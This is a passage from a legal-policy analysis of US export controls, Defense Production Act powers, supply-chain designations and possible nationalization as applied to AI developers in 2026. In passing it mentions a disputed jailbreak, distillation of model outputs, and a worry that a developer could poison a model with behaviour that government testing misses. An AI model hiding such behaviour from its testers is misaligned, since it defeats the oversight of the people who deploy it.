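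The best defence of the worldwide scope is that a Chinese or Russian agency could use an account in another country, so a ban limited to customers who report being in China or Russia would achieve very little. But the same reasoning undermines the order, because an American could still have asked the model a question and sent the answer abroad. To prevent this, Commerce would have had to restrict Americans as well, which export law does not allow it to do directly.

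The other ground was a section of the Export Control Reform Act, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), on emerging technologies essential to national security. It allows interim controls and expressly mentions informing a person that a licence is required, which supports the use of a letter. However, the section applies to technology the government has identified through a process involving several agencies and public comment. Officials could hardly have completed that process in the three days after Fable 5 came out, so Commerce would need to point to an earlier finding about a wider class of technology.

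A more basic limit is that both provisions give Commerce power only over exports, re-exports and transfers. Commerce therefore cannot use either to restrict access to a hosted model unless allowing someone to query the model counts as one of the three.

### Whether hosted access is an export

Suppose a lawyer in Toronto sends Fable 5 a question and gets an answer from a server in the United States. In its advisory opinions on cloud services, Commerce treated comparable cases as outside the export rules. According to a client alert by the law firm Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), this treatment requires that the foreign user be unable to download the software and receive no code, licence key or controlled technology. An ordinary Fable customer meets these conditions unless the answer itself contains controlled technology.

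If the lawyer asks the same question while on a business trip to New York, Commerce has to rely on the deemed-export rule in section 734.13, which requires a "release" of technology or source code to the foreign person. When the bureau revised the definition in 2016, it explained that a brief look at an item is not necessarily a release, and that theoretical or potential access is not one because it does not reveal the technology. The lawyer sees an answer on a screen and learns nothing about how the model works internally. Harvard Law Review calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat this exchange as a release.

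The rule on object code makes Commerce's position even harder to defend. Programmers write source code, and another program translates it into object code, which a computer can run but a person can hardly read. Section 734.13 leaves object code out of the definition of a deemed export. An American company can therefore give a foreign employee in Chicago a complete controlled program in object code without making a deemed export. Someone who only uses a program through a website receives much less than that employee.

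Model weights are arguably a kind of object code, since a computer can run them and people cannot read them. If so, Anthropic could share even the weights with foreign staff in the United States. The Diffusion Rule avoided this problem by classifying weights as technology, and according to the Harvard Law Review, access to them is probably a release of technology. Commerce has since deleted the entry that classified them this way, so it is now less certain that they count as technology.

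The government's most promising reply concerns distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and uses the answers to train another model. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and other Chinese developers of doing this to its models. If customers can extract a model's abilities through its answers, Commerce could argue that giving them access amounts to transferring the technology.

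Harvard Law Review answers that engineers can also, with difficulty, reconstruct source code from object code, yet the regulations do not treat object code as a release. That answer is good but incomplete, because the rule expressly excludes object code, while its drafters made no decision about AI models either way. Distillation also seems to be common, so "theoretical" is perhaps the wrong word for it. Still, it takes an enormous number of questions and produces an imitation with different weights. At most, the distillation argument would support a control on bulk use by suspected copiers, not a ban on the lawyer's single question.

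Commerce also has to show that the model is "technology", which the statute defines as information necessary for the development, production or use of some other item. Mayer Brown observes that Lutnick's letter did not name that other item, and that Commerce had never before treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The definition in the regulations does include the word "models", but that wording dates from 1996 or earlier, so it does little to show that a chatbot is covered.

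### Whether a model's answers are technology

Rozenshtein offers the government a better theory, based on the model's answers. If a model explains to a foreign user how to build a controlled item, the explanation may be "information necessary" to develop it. This avoids the problem of release, because the user has clearly received the answer. The control list already has entries for intrusion software, a category of hacking tools, so some answers about cyberattacks could qualify.

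The theory would not have justified the whole order, though, because most of what Fable 5 wrote had nothing to do with any controlled item. Even in cybersecurity, the existing entries make exceptions for people who report software flaws or respond to attacks. Rozenshtein accepts that Commerce would have to defend a complete ban as a precaution, by arguing that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably block dangerous answers. The legal question would then depend on how serious the jailbreak was, which the two sides disputed.

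Harvard Law Review objects that the letter named the two models but did not mention individual answers or the controlled items they might help someone build. It also objects that a ban on answers that do not exist yet is a ban on potential access, which the bureau has said is not a release. These objections are strong against the order that Lutnick signed, but they would be much weaker against a narrower order that required a licence for, say, providing foreign users with working attack code for unpatched software. Of the theories available to Commerce, the one behind such an order has the firmest basis in the regulations.

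### Published software and informational materials

Harvard Law Review suggests that Anthropic might have used the exception for published software in section 734.7, because so many people had access to Fable 5. This argument fits awkwardly with the company's main defence, which is that nothing has been exported because customers never receive the software. If they never receive it, it is hard to say that Anthropic has published it to them.

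The exception works far better for open-weight models because their developers publish the software, so export law has the least control over the models that are easiest to misuse without supervision. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that controls can still work for these models, but only if applied at the right chokepoints.

The Berman Amendment separately protects "informational materials", such as books and films, by limiting the president's power to impose economic sanctions under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. Sanctions law could otherwise be useful to the government, since the Treasury has already used it to ban certain cloud-based services for Russia. But Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act, which has no such limit, so the amendment would matter mainly if the government tried to defend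 the order, or issue another one, under the sanctions statute.

### The lawsuit

The first court challenge came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes software for lawyers. Some of its developers are Canadians working from Canada, and it had been building Fable 5 into its products. On June 23 it sued in the federal district court in Washington to have the order set aside, The Next Web (2026) reported. According to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026), Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential", saying it could never recover the lost time in such a fast-moving market.

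Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under both the Export Control Reform Act and the sanctions statute. According to the complaint, as reported in TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, no existing classification covers access to a model in the cloud. Legion also had to explain why it was suing the government when Anthropic had turned off the model. It answered that Anthropic had only obeyed a command under threat of penalties.

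The Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from judicial review under the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for a suit like Legion's. Legion therefore had to show that Commerce had acted wholly outside its authority or violated the Constitution, which is harder than showing that it made a legal mistake. This obstacle had little to do with the meaning of "export".

The other obstacle appeared a week after the suit began, when Commerce lifted the order. Courts do not normally decide disputes that have ended, but they make an exception when a defendant stops voluntarily and could easily start again. Legion could fairly argue that the exception applies because Commerce could quickly issue another letter. Public reports show no ruling in the case since then. Unless a judge rules on it, developers will have to plan without knowing whether courts would uphold Commerce's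 power to issue such orders.

### Congress and the November chip rule

The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would answer part of the question. Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) explains that Commerce could use the bill's new power only after finding that an item's use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. After the House vote, the bill went to the Senate Banking Committee, according to Latham & Watkins (2026). It was still moving through Congress on July 30, when the law firm Freshfields published *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026). It will lapse unless both chambers pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

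The sponsors were mainly concerned with chips. Senator Dave McCormick introduced the Senate version with Senator Ron Wyden. He complained that hostile users can train models on American chips through the cloud and that the bureau "has no authority to require a license", according to MyChesCo's *Senators Target Cloud Loophole as AI and Chip Security Risks Mount*.

CongressDocket's *A bill to amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018* says that the Senate bill covers cloud infrastructure services (rented computing power), and only for users connected to China and other listed countries. The bill would probably not have authorised the June 2026 order, because a subscription to a finished chatbot is a different kind of service and Canada is not on the list. The House text is broad enough to cover hosted access to a model, provided that the model is an item under the regulations. IAPS's *Remote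 Access Security Act (RASA)* argues that the Senate should widen its definition of cloud infrastructure.

The Commerce Department regulated chip exports without waiting for Congress. Its November 2026 rule requires exporters to get a licence for advanced chips if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides large amounts of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of processing performance, or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The rule also covers a data centre that starts serving such customers after buying the chips.

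The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the rule as aligning remote use with existing controls on shipments. The rule is legally more cautious than the June 2026 order because Commerce tied the licence to the export of a physical chip, which it clearly has the power to control, and did not need to argue that remote use is itself an export. The rule does not apply when an American developer serves a customer in Toronto from its own servers.

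## Defense production powers and compelled supply

Export law can stop a developer from supplying a model, while the Defense Production Act (DPA) can force it to supply one. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department now calls itself the Department of War, threatened to use the act against Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use Claude for every lawful purpose. Instead of carrying out that threat, Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and federal courts in California and Washington have since disagreed about whether he acted lawfully.

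### What the act allows

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 for the Korean War. Four of its seven titles lapsed in 1953. They had let the president requisition property, control wages and prices, settle labour disputes and restrict credit. The president therefore cannot use today's act to seize a developer's data centres or model weights, and would need another legal basis to do so.

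Title I of the Defense Production Act contains the power to compel supply. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) divides Title I's main clause, 50 U.S.C. 4511(a), into two parts. Under the first, the president can require companies to prioritize contracts he considers necessary for national defense over "any other contract or order". The government regularly places these priority orders, known as rated orders, including for software and IT services.

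The second part goes much further, letting the president make any company he finds capable of a contract accept and perform it, and allocate materials, services and facilities "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary. Officials used this part to ration aluminium and copper during the Korean War, and the Trump and Biden administrations used it to redirect vaccines and test kits during the coronavirus pandemic. But James Baker, a law professor and former chief judge of the military's appeals court, found that presidents have barely used the allocation power since the 1950s. Courts have therefore said little about its limits.

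Title III provides money to expand production. According to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026), President Trump announced plans on October 8 to spend up to $150 million of it on petroleum production, storage and logistics at refineries. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) describes a payment for a pipeline to carry natural gas from Pennsylvania to New York. The government could offer a developer similar help with a data centre, but the developer could turn it down.

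Title VII holds the general provisions, including a power to demand information from companies. It also lets competitors make voluntary agreements under government supervision, with some protection from antitrust suits, once the president finds a possible threat to national defense. Trump made such a finding about munitions and supply chains on June 11, 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*. A president could use the same provision to let rival AI developers agree on how to protect their model weights.

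The phrase "national defense" does little to limit these powers. Farber (2026), in *Would You Believe That, by Law, Renewables are a National Defense Priority?*, notes that it covers renewable energy. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, complains that administrations of both parties have stretched the definition to subsidise industries they favour. A developer whose model the armed forces already use would have almost no chance of successfully arguing that the act does not apply to it.

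The act is temporary, and the extension in force when Hegseth made his threat ran only through September 2026. Agencies have continued to use the act since then. The refinery announcement came after that date, and Newsroom America links the act to a survey of about 500 manufacturers that the Pentagon and the Commerce Department announced in November. This evidence is indirect, because agencies may still honour commitments made before an expiry date. But the refinery money appears to be a new commitment, and one expiry clause covers nearly all of Titles I, III and VII, so Title I was probably still in force in late 2026.

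### From reporting duties to the threat against Anthropic

President Biden was the first to apply the Defense Production Act to frontier models. His 2023 executive order on AI used Title VII to make developers report on their training runs, safety tests and model weights. Republicans called this overreach, and President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. As Rozenshtein observes, the precedent makes it harder for a developer to argue that the act does not cover AI at all. It gives the government little help beyond that, because reporting on a model is a far lighter duty than handing it over on the government's terms.

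The dispute with Anthropic began as a contract negotiation. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the largely undisputed history. Since March 2025 the Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a set of models Anthropic made for national-security customers. In July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn it asked Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept two, which prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

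Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. But he said that if Anthropic did not agree by 5 p.m. on February 27, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the DPA to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

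Hegseth apparently had Title I in mind, since no other title still in force would let him compel supply. A Title I order could have required priority access to the existing Claude, to the same Claude without the contractual limits, or to a version Anthropic had retrained, and the law treats these three requirements very differently.

### Priority access to the existing model

The Pentagon's mildest demand would be for priority access to the same Claude that other customers buy. If computing power ran short, the military's requests would run before everyone else's. The government normally uses the priorities clause this way, and Rozenshtein regards the power as well established.

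A Commerce Department regulation, 15 C.F.R. 700.13(c), lists the grounds on which a company may reject a rated order. One is that the order is for "an item not supplied or for a service not performed". This ground might cover a model that the developer had never offered to anyone, but it would not cover one that the developer already sells.

The constitutional arguments are weak here too. Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect Congress to speak clearly when it gives officials a power of vast economic or political importance, and Congress clearly gave them the power to require that companies fill some orders first. A free-speech claim would probably fail, because a company expresses no opinion by serving one customer before another.

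An order of this kind would have been lawful but of little use to Hegseth, because the Pentagon already had Claude and objected to the terms.

### The same model without the contractual limits

Hegseth most likely wanted the same model on new terms. His lawyers could have argued that Claude without the restrictions is the same product, with the same weights and abilities. Facts that emerged later in the California case support this argument. The limits on military use existed only in the contract, so removing them would not have required changing the software. Anthropic could not enforce the limits technically or directly see what the Pentagon did with the model.

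Anthropic could have replied that its restrictions are part of the service it sells. Its policy for the Pentagon had always contained the two prohibitions, so it could have said it had never performed the service Hegseth was asking for. The regulation also lets a company refuse a buyer who will not or cannot accept its "regularly established terms", and a usage policy that had applied for two years looks like one of those terms.

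The Commerce Department can, however, override this protection by directing a company to accept the order. The government could also have relied on the allocation power and its reference to "conditions". Charlie Bullock, who has studied how the act applies to AI, thought neither side's argument was "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation clause arguably favours the government.

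The major questions doctrine would have helped Anthropic somewhat. The Supreme Court had recently used it to strike down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs, and a judge might doubt that Congress meant a clause written to ration metals to set the rules for autonomous weapons. But Congress plainly meant the DPA to authorise some compulsion, so the doctrine is a smaller obstacle for the government here than under a statute that never mentions directing industry.

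The speech argument is weaker because a contractual limit mostly governs what the customer does. Anthropic could have supplied Claude under protest and continued to criticise the Pentagon in public. Overall, the government had a slightly better case on this demand, provided Commerce first removed the company's default right to refuse.

### A retrained model

Anthropic also trains Claude to avoid some harmful acts. Changing a contract would not remove that training, so Hegseth would have needed a different model. The government had some textual support for demanding one, because the Defense Production Act's definition of "services" includes developing a critical technology item. It could also have cited Claude Gov as evidence that Anthropic already adapts models for national-security customers.

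Baker reports that agencies such as the Department of Homeland Security believe they can make companies accept contracts for products they do not ordinarily make. He argues that Congress should have stated this power clearly if it meant to grant it, and did not. The regulation also favours the developer, because a model that nobody has trained is an item the company does not supply. Evidence in the California case strengthens this point by showing that engineers cannot update Claude like ordinary software and must train a new model to replace the old one.

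Rozenshtein's closest comparison is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused one such request, finding that the government wanted a power Congress had chosen not to grant. The government would have a stronger legal basis under the DPA, because the FBI was relying on the All Writs Act, a general statute that fills gaps in court procedure. But the judge's reluctance to make a company build something contrary to its own product would still apply. The major questions doctrine applies most strongly to this demand because it is the furthest from anything Congress described.

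The speech argument is also strongest here. If a developer makes editorial choices when it trains a model, an order to retrain the model would compel the developer to express values it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court accepted that some algorithmic selection of content is protected expression, but several justices doubted how far that protection extends. It is unclear whether it covers training a language model. Anthropic would probably have won on the statute before a judge needed to decide the speech question.

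### The threat as leverage

A developer that disobeys a DPA order risks criminal penalties. Bullock therefore expected Anthropic to comply under protest and immediately ask a court to suspend the order, which a judge can sometimes do within days.

Rozenshtein thought Hegseth might not need a court victory, because a credible threat could be enough to change a company's behaviour. Other leading developers had reportedly already accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and xAI had accepted them for classified work as well. Anthropic did not give in, so the threat failed in the only case with a public outcome. A smaller company, or one more dependent on military contracts, might have given in.

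### The supply-chain-risk designation

On the afternoon of February 27, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and others. Just over an hour later, Hegseth directed his department to designate the company a supply-chain risk and said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Both men announced their decisions on social media.

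The formal determinations followed on March 3 under two statutes. Congress enacted the first, 10 U.S.C. 3252, in the 2011 defense authorization act because it feared attacks on military computer systems through their suppliers. The statute lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from national-security systems to reduce the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert them. The second, 41 U.S.C. 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It covers sabotage or manipulation by any person, so on its face it does not require the government to show that the supplier is an adversary.

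Anthropic had to challenge the two determinations in different courts. A company excluded under the 2018 act must petition the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, within 60 days (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Anthropic did so on March 9, and on the same day filed an ordinary lawsuit in San Francisco against the other determination and the two social media orders.

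### The Pentagon's case for control

The Pentagon mainly argues that the government, rather than a supplier, should decide how the United States fights. Voters elect the president, Congress writes the laws on war and surveillance, and officers answer for breaking them, but no voter approved Anthropic's usage policy. Hegseth told Amodei that the department's other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over it. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, makes the point more carefully for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a company reserving control over the lawful uses of a tool it makes and the military relies on.

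Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said the company's leaders told him at a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the two limits. An officer in a fast-moving battle could not sensibly wait for that call. Michael also said an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, although Amodei later confirmed that the company had no objection. In his memorandum recommending the designation, Michael warned that the Pentagon would be running a "black box" that a hostile supplier might disable or secretly alter.

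Amodei answered that private companies do not make military decisions and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. He defended the two limits partly by saying that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. Such advice from a manufacturer is useful, but the Pentagon has a real grievance, because an engine maker that tells the air force what its engines can withstand does not usually reserve the right to forbid a mission.

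The grievance justifies refusing to buy Claude, but it is a weaker reason for punishing the company, especially since Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

### The California judgment

In the San Francisco case, Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction on March 26 that blocked the president's order, Hegseth's ban and the designation under section 3252. She left the Pentagon free to change suppliers by lawful means. The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit but did not ask for an emergency stay, and both sides agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

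On August 27 Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public criticism. In his post, Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance", and Michael had written in his memorandum that the risk had grown because the company was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin also found that the government had violated due process by acting on the allegations before Anthropic had a chance to answer them.

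The designation also failed under the statute's text. Lin read section 3252 as aimed at covert acts such as hiding malicious code, and in her view Anthropic's open insistence on contract terms did not make it an adversary. The government conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity with the company. Hegseth had also skipped required steps. Nothing in the record showed that he had considered less intrusive measures, and Michael had written the risk assessment that the regulations assign to the under secretary for intelligence.

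Michael's technical argument also fared badly. Anthropic submitted evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government did not contradict this. The government then argued that the company might poison a future version. Lin replied that the Pentagon tests each new model and decides when to install it. Such tests might miss a behaviour that a developer had deliberately hidden, but the government offered no evidence that they would.

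Lin also used the DPA threat against the government. Hegseth had proposed treating Anthropic as essential to national security a few days before calling it a danger. The two positions are partly compatible, since an army can depend on a supplier it distrusts, and dependence makes distrust more serious. But a DPA order would have kept Anthropic's engineers building models for the military, which is hard to reconcile with suspecting them of sabotage. Michael's email to Amodei about a new contract on March 4, the day after the formal determination, was more damaging to the government's case. He wrote, "I think we are very close here."

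The government won on a few points. Lin rejected the claim that the president had violated the separation of powers and found that several agencies had taken no unlawful final action. She also repeated that the Pentagon may choose whichever AI supplier it likes. Her ruling protects Anthropic's right to argue publicly for limits on military AI, but it does not require the government to accept those limits in a contract.

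### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The appeals court in Washington, by contrast, refused on April 8 to suspend the exclusion under the 2018 act while the case continued. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the judges weighed what they called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against court interference in how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that at the hearing in May, two of the three judges, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, questioned whether they could second-guess Hegseth at all.

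The D.C. Circuit ruled against Anthropic on September 25. Judge Katsas, joined by Judge Rao, wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a national-security risk in the continued use of Claude in its systems, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). He held that Hegseth had violated neither the 2018 act nor the Constitution, and that weighing the risks of a new technology was the secretary's job. Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

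Part of the disagreement with Lin comes from the difference between the statutes, since she could rely on the word "adversary", which the 2018 definition does not use. The constitutional conclusions are harder to reconcile. Lin was also judging the president's order and Hegseth's much broader ban, but the two courts disagreed on whether officials had punished Anthropic for its speech and whether they had denied it a fair process.

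Critics say the D.C. Circuit majority read the 2018 act too broadly. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, faults the judges for relying on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling when Congress's own words described a different kind of threat. CCIA, a technology trade association, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision leaves contractors uncertain about what counts as a risk. The concern is reasonable because, if a supplier's open refusal of a contract term can support an exclusion, a defense secretary can press developers for better terms without meeting the DPA's requirements.

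On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic argued in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary power over every contractor "absent any evidence of hostility or bad motive". The case was still open in mid-November. Public reports show no later ruling in the California case.

For now the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems, including those its contractors run for it, because the exclusion under the 2018 act stands. Lin's judgment prevents the Pentagon from enforcing Hegseth's wider ban on doing business with Anthropic. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicts that the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed its panels' pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are limited evidence for a forecast,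 but they show that the full court has been willing to overrule its panels on executive power.

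## Government takeover: precedents and legal limits

Export controls and the Defense Production Act leave a developer in private hands. Some politicians and writers want the government to take the companies over, which they usually call nationalization. The word covers four arrangements, which the law treats differently:

- full ownership, where the government permanently acquires a company or its main assets;
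- temporary operation, where officials run a business during an emergency and then give it back;
- an equity stake, where the government holds some of the shares;
- control by contract or regulation, where private owners keep the company but have to run it on the government's terms.

### Railroads and telephones in the First World War

In December 1917, with freight cars jammed around the eastern ports, President Wilson took control of most of the country's railroads under a 1916 army funding act that let the president take over transport systems in wartime. Three months later, Congress set each railroad's yearly compensation at its average annual operating income for the three years to June 1917. Shareholders kept their shares, and the railroads' own officers mostly kept running the trains under a new federal Railroad Administration. The rail unions wanted the government to buy the lines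 permanently, but Congress returned them on March 1, 1920. The government lost more than $1 billion, partly because wages and other costs rose faster than fares and freight rates.

The telephone and telegraph companies followed in August 1918, under a joint resolution Congress had passed the month before. Wilson put the postmaster general, Albert Burleson, in charge. Burleson agreed to cover AT&T's interest payments and its usual dividend, then raised long-distance rates and began charging for new connections. Federal control lasted a year, most of it after the fighting had stopped. When South Dakota challenged the new rates, the Supreme Court refused to examine whether the war had required the takeover, because Congress had left that judgement to the president.

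With a statute behind him, then, a president had little to fear from the courts, and AT&T's shareholders had little to complain about.

### The atomic energy monopoly

In the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, Congress made a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, the owner of all fissile material in the United States, including any that companies might produce later. Fissile material is the uranium or plutonium that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. Congress promised private owners just compensation, but the government owed little because the wartime Manhattan Project had produced nearly all of the material at public expense.

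The Atomic Energy Commission owned its laboratories and plants but hired others to run them. The University of California managed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, and the chemical company Union Carbide ran the plants at Oak Ridge.

Congress ended the strict monopoly in 1954, after eight years, because it wanted a civilian nuclear power industry. Companies could own reactors under a federal licence, although they had to lease their fissile fuel from the government until a 1964 law let them own it.

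This history is a poor guide to the cost of a national AI project, although supporters of such a project often cite it. Congress took over nuclear energy before a private industry existed, but it would have to buy AI companies from millions of shareholders.

### The steel seizure and presidential authority

In April 1952, during the Korean War, American steelworkers were about to strike. President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take possession of most of the country's steel mills, and Sawyer told the companies' presidents to keep running them for the government. Truman relied on his constitutional powers as president and commander in chief rather than on a statute. The Defense Production Act allowed the government to requisition property at the time, but his lawyers thought its procedures were too slow.

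The companies sued, and in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952) the Supreme Court ruled six to three against Truman. The seizure had lasted eight weeks. The companies got their mills back, and the workers went on strike for 53 days. No court ever set compensation for the seizure.

Courts now mostly use the test in Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion, which sorts presidential acts by what Congress has said about them:

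- If Congress has authorised the act, the president's power is at its greatest.
- If Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the president acts in a "zone of twilight", where the result depends heavily on events.
- If the act goes against the will of Congress, the president's power is at its weakest, because he can rely only on powers that the Constitution gives to him alone.

Justice Jackson placed the steel seizure in the category where presidential power is weakest, because Congress had already set procedures for seizing property and Truman had not followed them. Other justices stressed that in 1947 Congress had considered and rejected a power to seize plants in labour disputes.

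A president who wanted to seize an AI developer today would first look for a statute. Section 18 of the Military Selective Service Act lets the president take possession of a plant or other facility whose owner refuses a compulsory order for military goods. Section 706 of the Communications Act allows federal control of wire-communication facilities during a war or threat of war. Both require compensation. But section 18 concerns "articles or materials", which does not describe a hosted model well, and a data centre that runs a model for users over the internet is not obviously a communications facility. A court that has just struck down emergency tariffs for lack of clear authority would probably not interpret either statute to cover a whole company.

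Without a statute, the president would have to argue that Congress has been silent about AI. The owners would reply that Congress let the Defense Production Act's requisition power lapse in 1953. That is weaker evidence of opposition than the 1947 vote, since Congress may have thought the emergency was over. But Truman lost *Youngstown* during a war, over steel, which every weapon needed. A president acting alone would probably lose too, unless the emergency were much worse or Congress quickly approved the seizure.

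### Shares in private companies

Since the 1950s, the federal government has mostly avoided taking stakes in private companies. The main exception came after the 2008 financial crisis, when Congress created a rescue fund that the Bush and Obama administrations used to buy shares in failing banks and carmakers. The government put about $50 billion into General Motors and received 60.8 percent of the company, according to the Cato Institute's *The Conspicuous Fist of Trump’s State Corporatism*. It sold the shares over the next few years at a loss of $10.5 billion. The plan was "to rescue and get out", according to Tad DeHaven, a Cato analyst quoted in PBS's *What economic and policy experts think about the U.S. government's stake*.

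President Trump's second administration has bought stakes in companies that have not failed. In August 2025 it acquired 9.9 percent of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, mostly by converting grants that Congress had funded under the CHIPS Act into shares. SoftwareSeni's *US Government Equity Stakes in Intel* reports that the government paid $20.47 a share, received no board seat, and promised to vote as management recommends. The government still holds the stake, and Intel's share price rose more than sixfold in ten months, according to the Cato Institute's *The Government's Intel Bet Was Even Worse Than Expected*, which nonetheless considers the purchase a mistake. The Council on Foreign Relations' tracker, *Washington's Growing Portfolio*, lists thirty such deals since January 2025, worth $26.7 billion in all.

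The U.S. government's stakes in companies give it less control than the word "nationalization" suggests. Fortune's *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes* (2026) reports that the Intel deal cancelled the clawback and profit-sharing terms of an earlier $2.2 billion grant, so the government lost some control over Intel when it became a shareholder. By contrast, the "golden share" it obtained in U.S. Steel in 2025 carries no equity but lets it block certain company decisions.

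Whether Intel had a real choice is disputed. Techdirt's *With Intel, Trump Continues His Race To Violate Every Clause* argues that Trump obtained the shares by threats and that this was a taking, a government acquisition of private property for which the Constitution requires payment. The argument has some merit, because officials may not use one power to extract something unrelated. But Intel signed the agreement and received money for the shares, so it has little reason to sue.

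AI developers may be the next companies in which the government takes a stake. In June 2026 Trump spoke of giving the public a share in AI companies, telling reporters, "You make them a partnership in this revolution" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). The following month, *OpenAI Reportedly in Talks to Give Trump Administration 5% Stake* (NBC Palm Springs, 2026) described an early proposal under which leading developers would each put 5 percent of their equity into a government fund. OpenAI's share would have been worth $42.6 billion at its March valuation, and would be worth about $62.5 billion at the $1.25 trillion valuation reported in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026). A gift of shares raises no question of compensation, though a plan of that size would probably need an act of Congress.

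### What the government would have to pay

The Fifth Amendment lets the government take private property for public use if it pays "just compensation". Courts normally set this at the market price on the day of the taking, meaning what a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. They measure the owner's loss rather than the government's gain. They ignore a rise in price caused by the government's own urgent need for the property, and try to ignore a fall caused by news of the seizure.

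Temporary government control can also be a taking that requires compensation. In *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951), the Supreme Court required the government to pay for losses at a coal mine it had controlled for several months in 1943, although the owner had kept title. *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949) is closer to the case of an AI developer. The army had taken over a laundry in Omaha for more than three years, and the Court held that the owner could claim compensation for lost customers as well as for the building and machines. A developer could use *Kimball* to demand payment for its customer relationships if the government took over its whole business.

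The two constitutional tests are connected. Justice William Douglas reasoned in *Youngstown* that only Congress can authorise a seizure, because only Congress can raise the money to pay for it. If officials seize property without authority, the owner's better remedy is an injunction to get it back, which the steel companies won.

Anthropic is a convenient example because it now has a market price. It sold shares to the public in November 2026 at $83 each, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). If the government had taken every share at that price, it would have had to pay about 56 times the value of all thirty deals on the CFR tracker.

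The compensation bill would depend heavily on the valuation date. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Surges In Market Debut After Biggest IPO On Record* (2026) reports that the shares closed their first day of trading at $97.17, after the company's value had passed $2 trillion at one point. At the closing price, the bill would have been about $1.76 trillion, up some $250 billion in one day. Shareholders would also point out that buyers of whole companies usually pay more than the market price. A 20 percent premium on the original $1.5 trillion would add $300 billion.

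The government would get some of that money back along with the company. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a reading of the disclosure document for the share sale, reports that the company had $131 billion on hand before the sale. The sale then raised about $93.5 billion, based on the number of shares Anthropic (2026) announced. But the government would also inherit commitments to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power.

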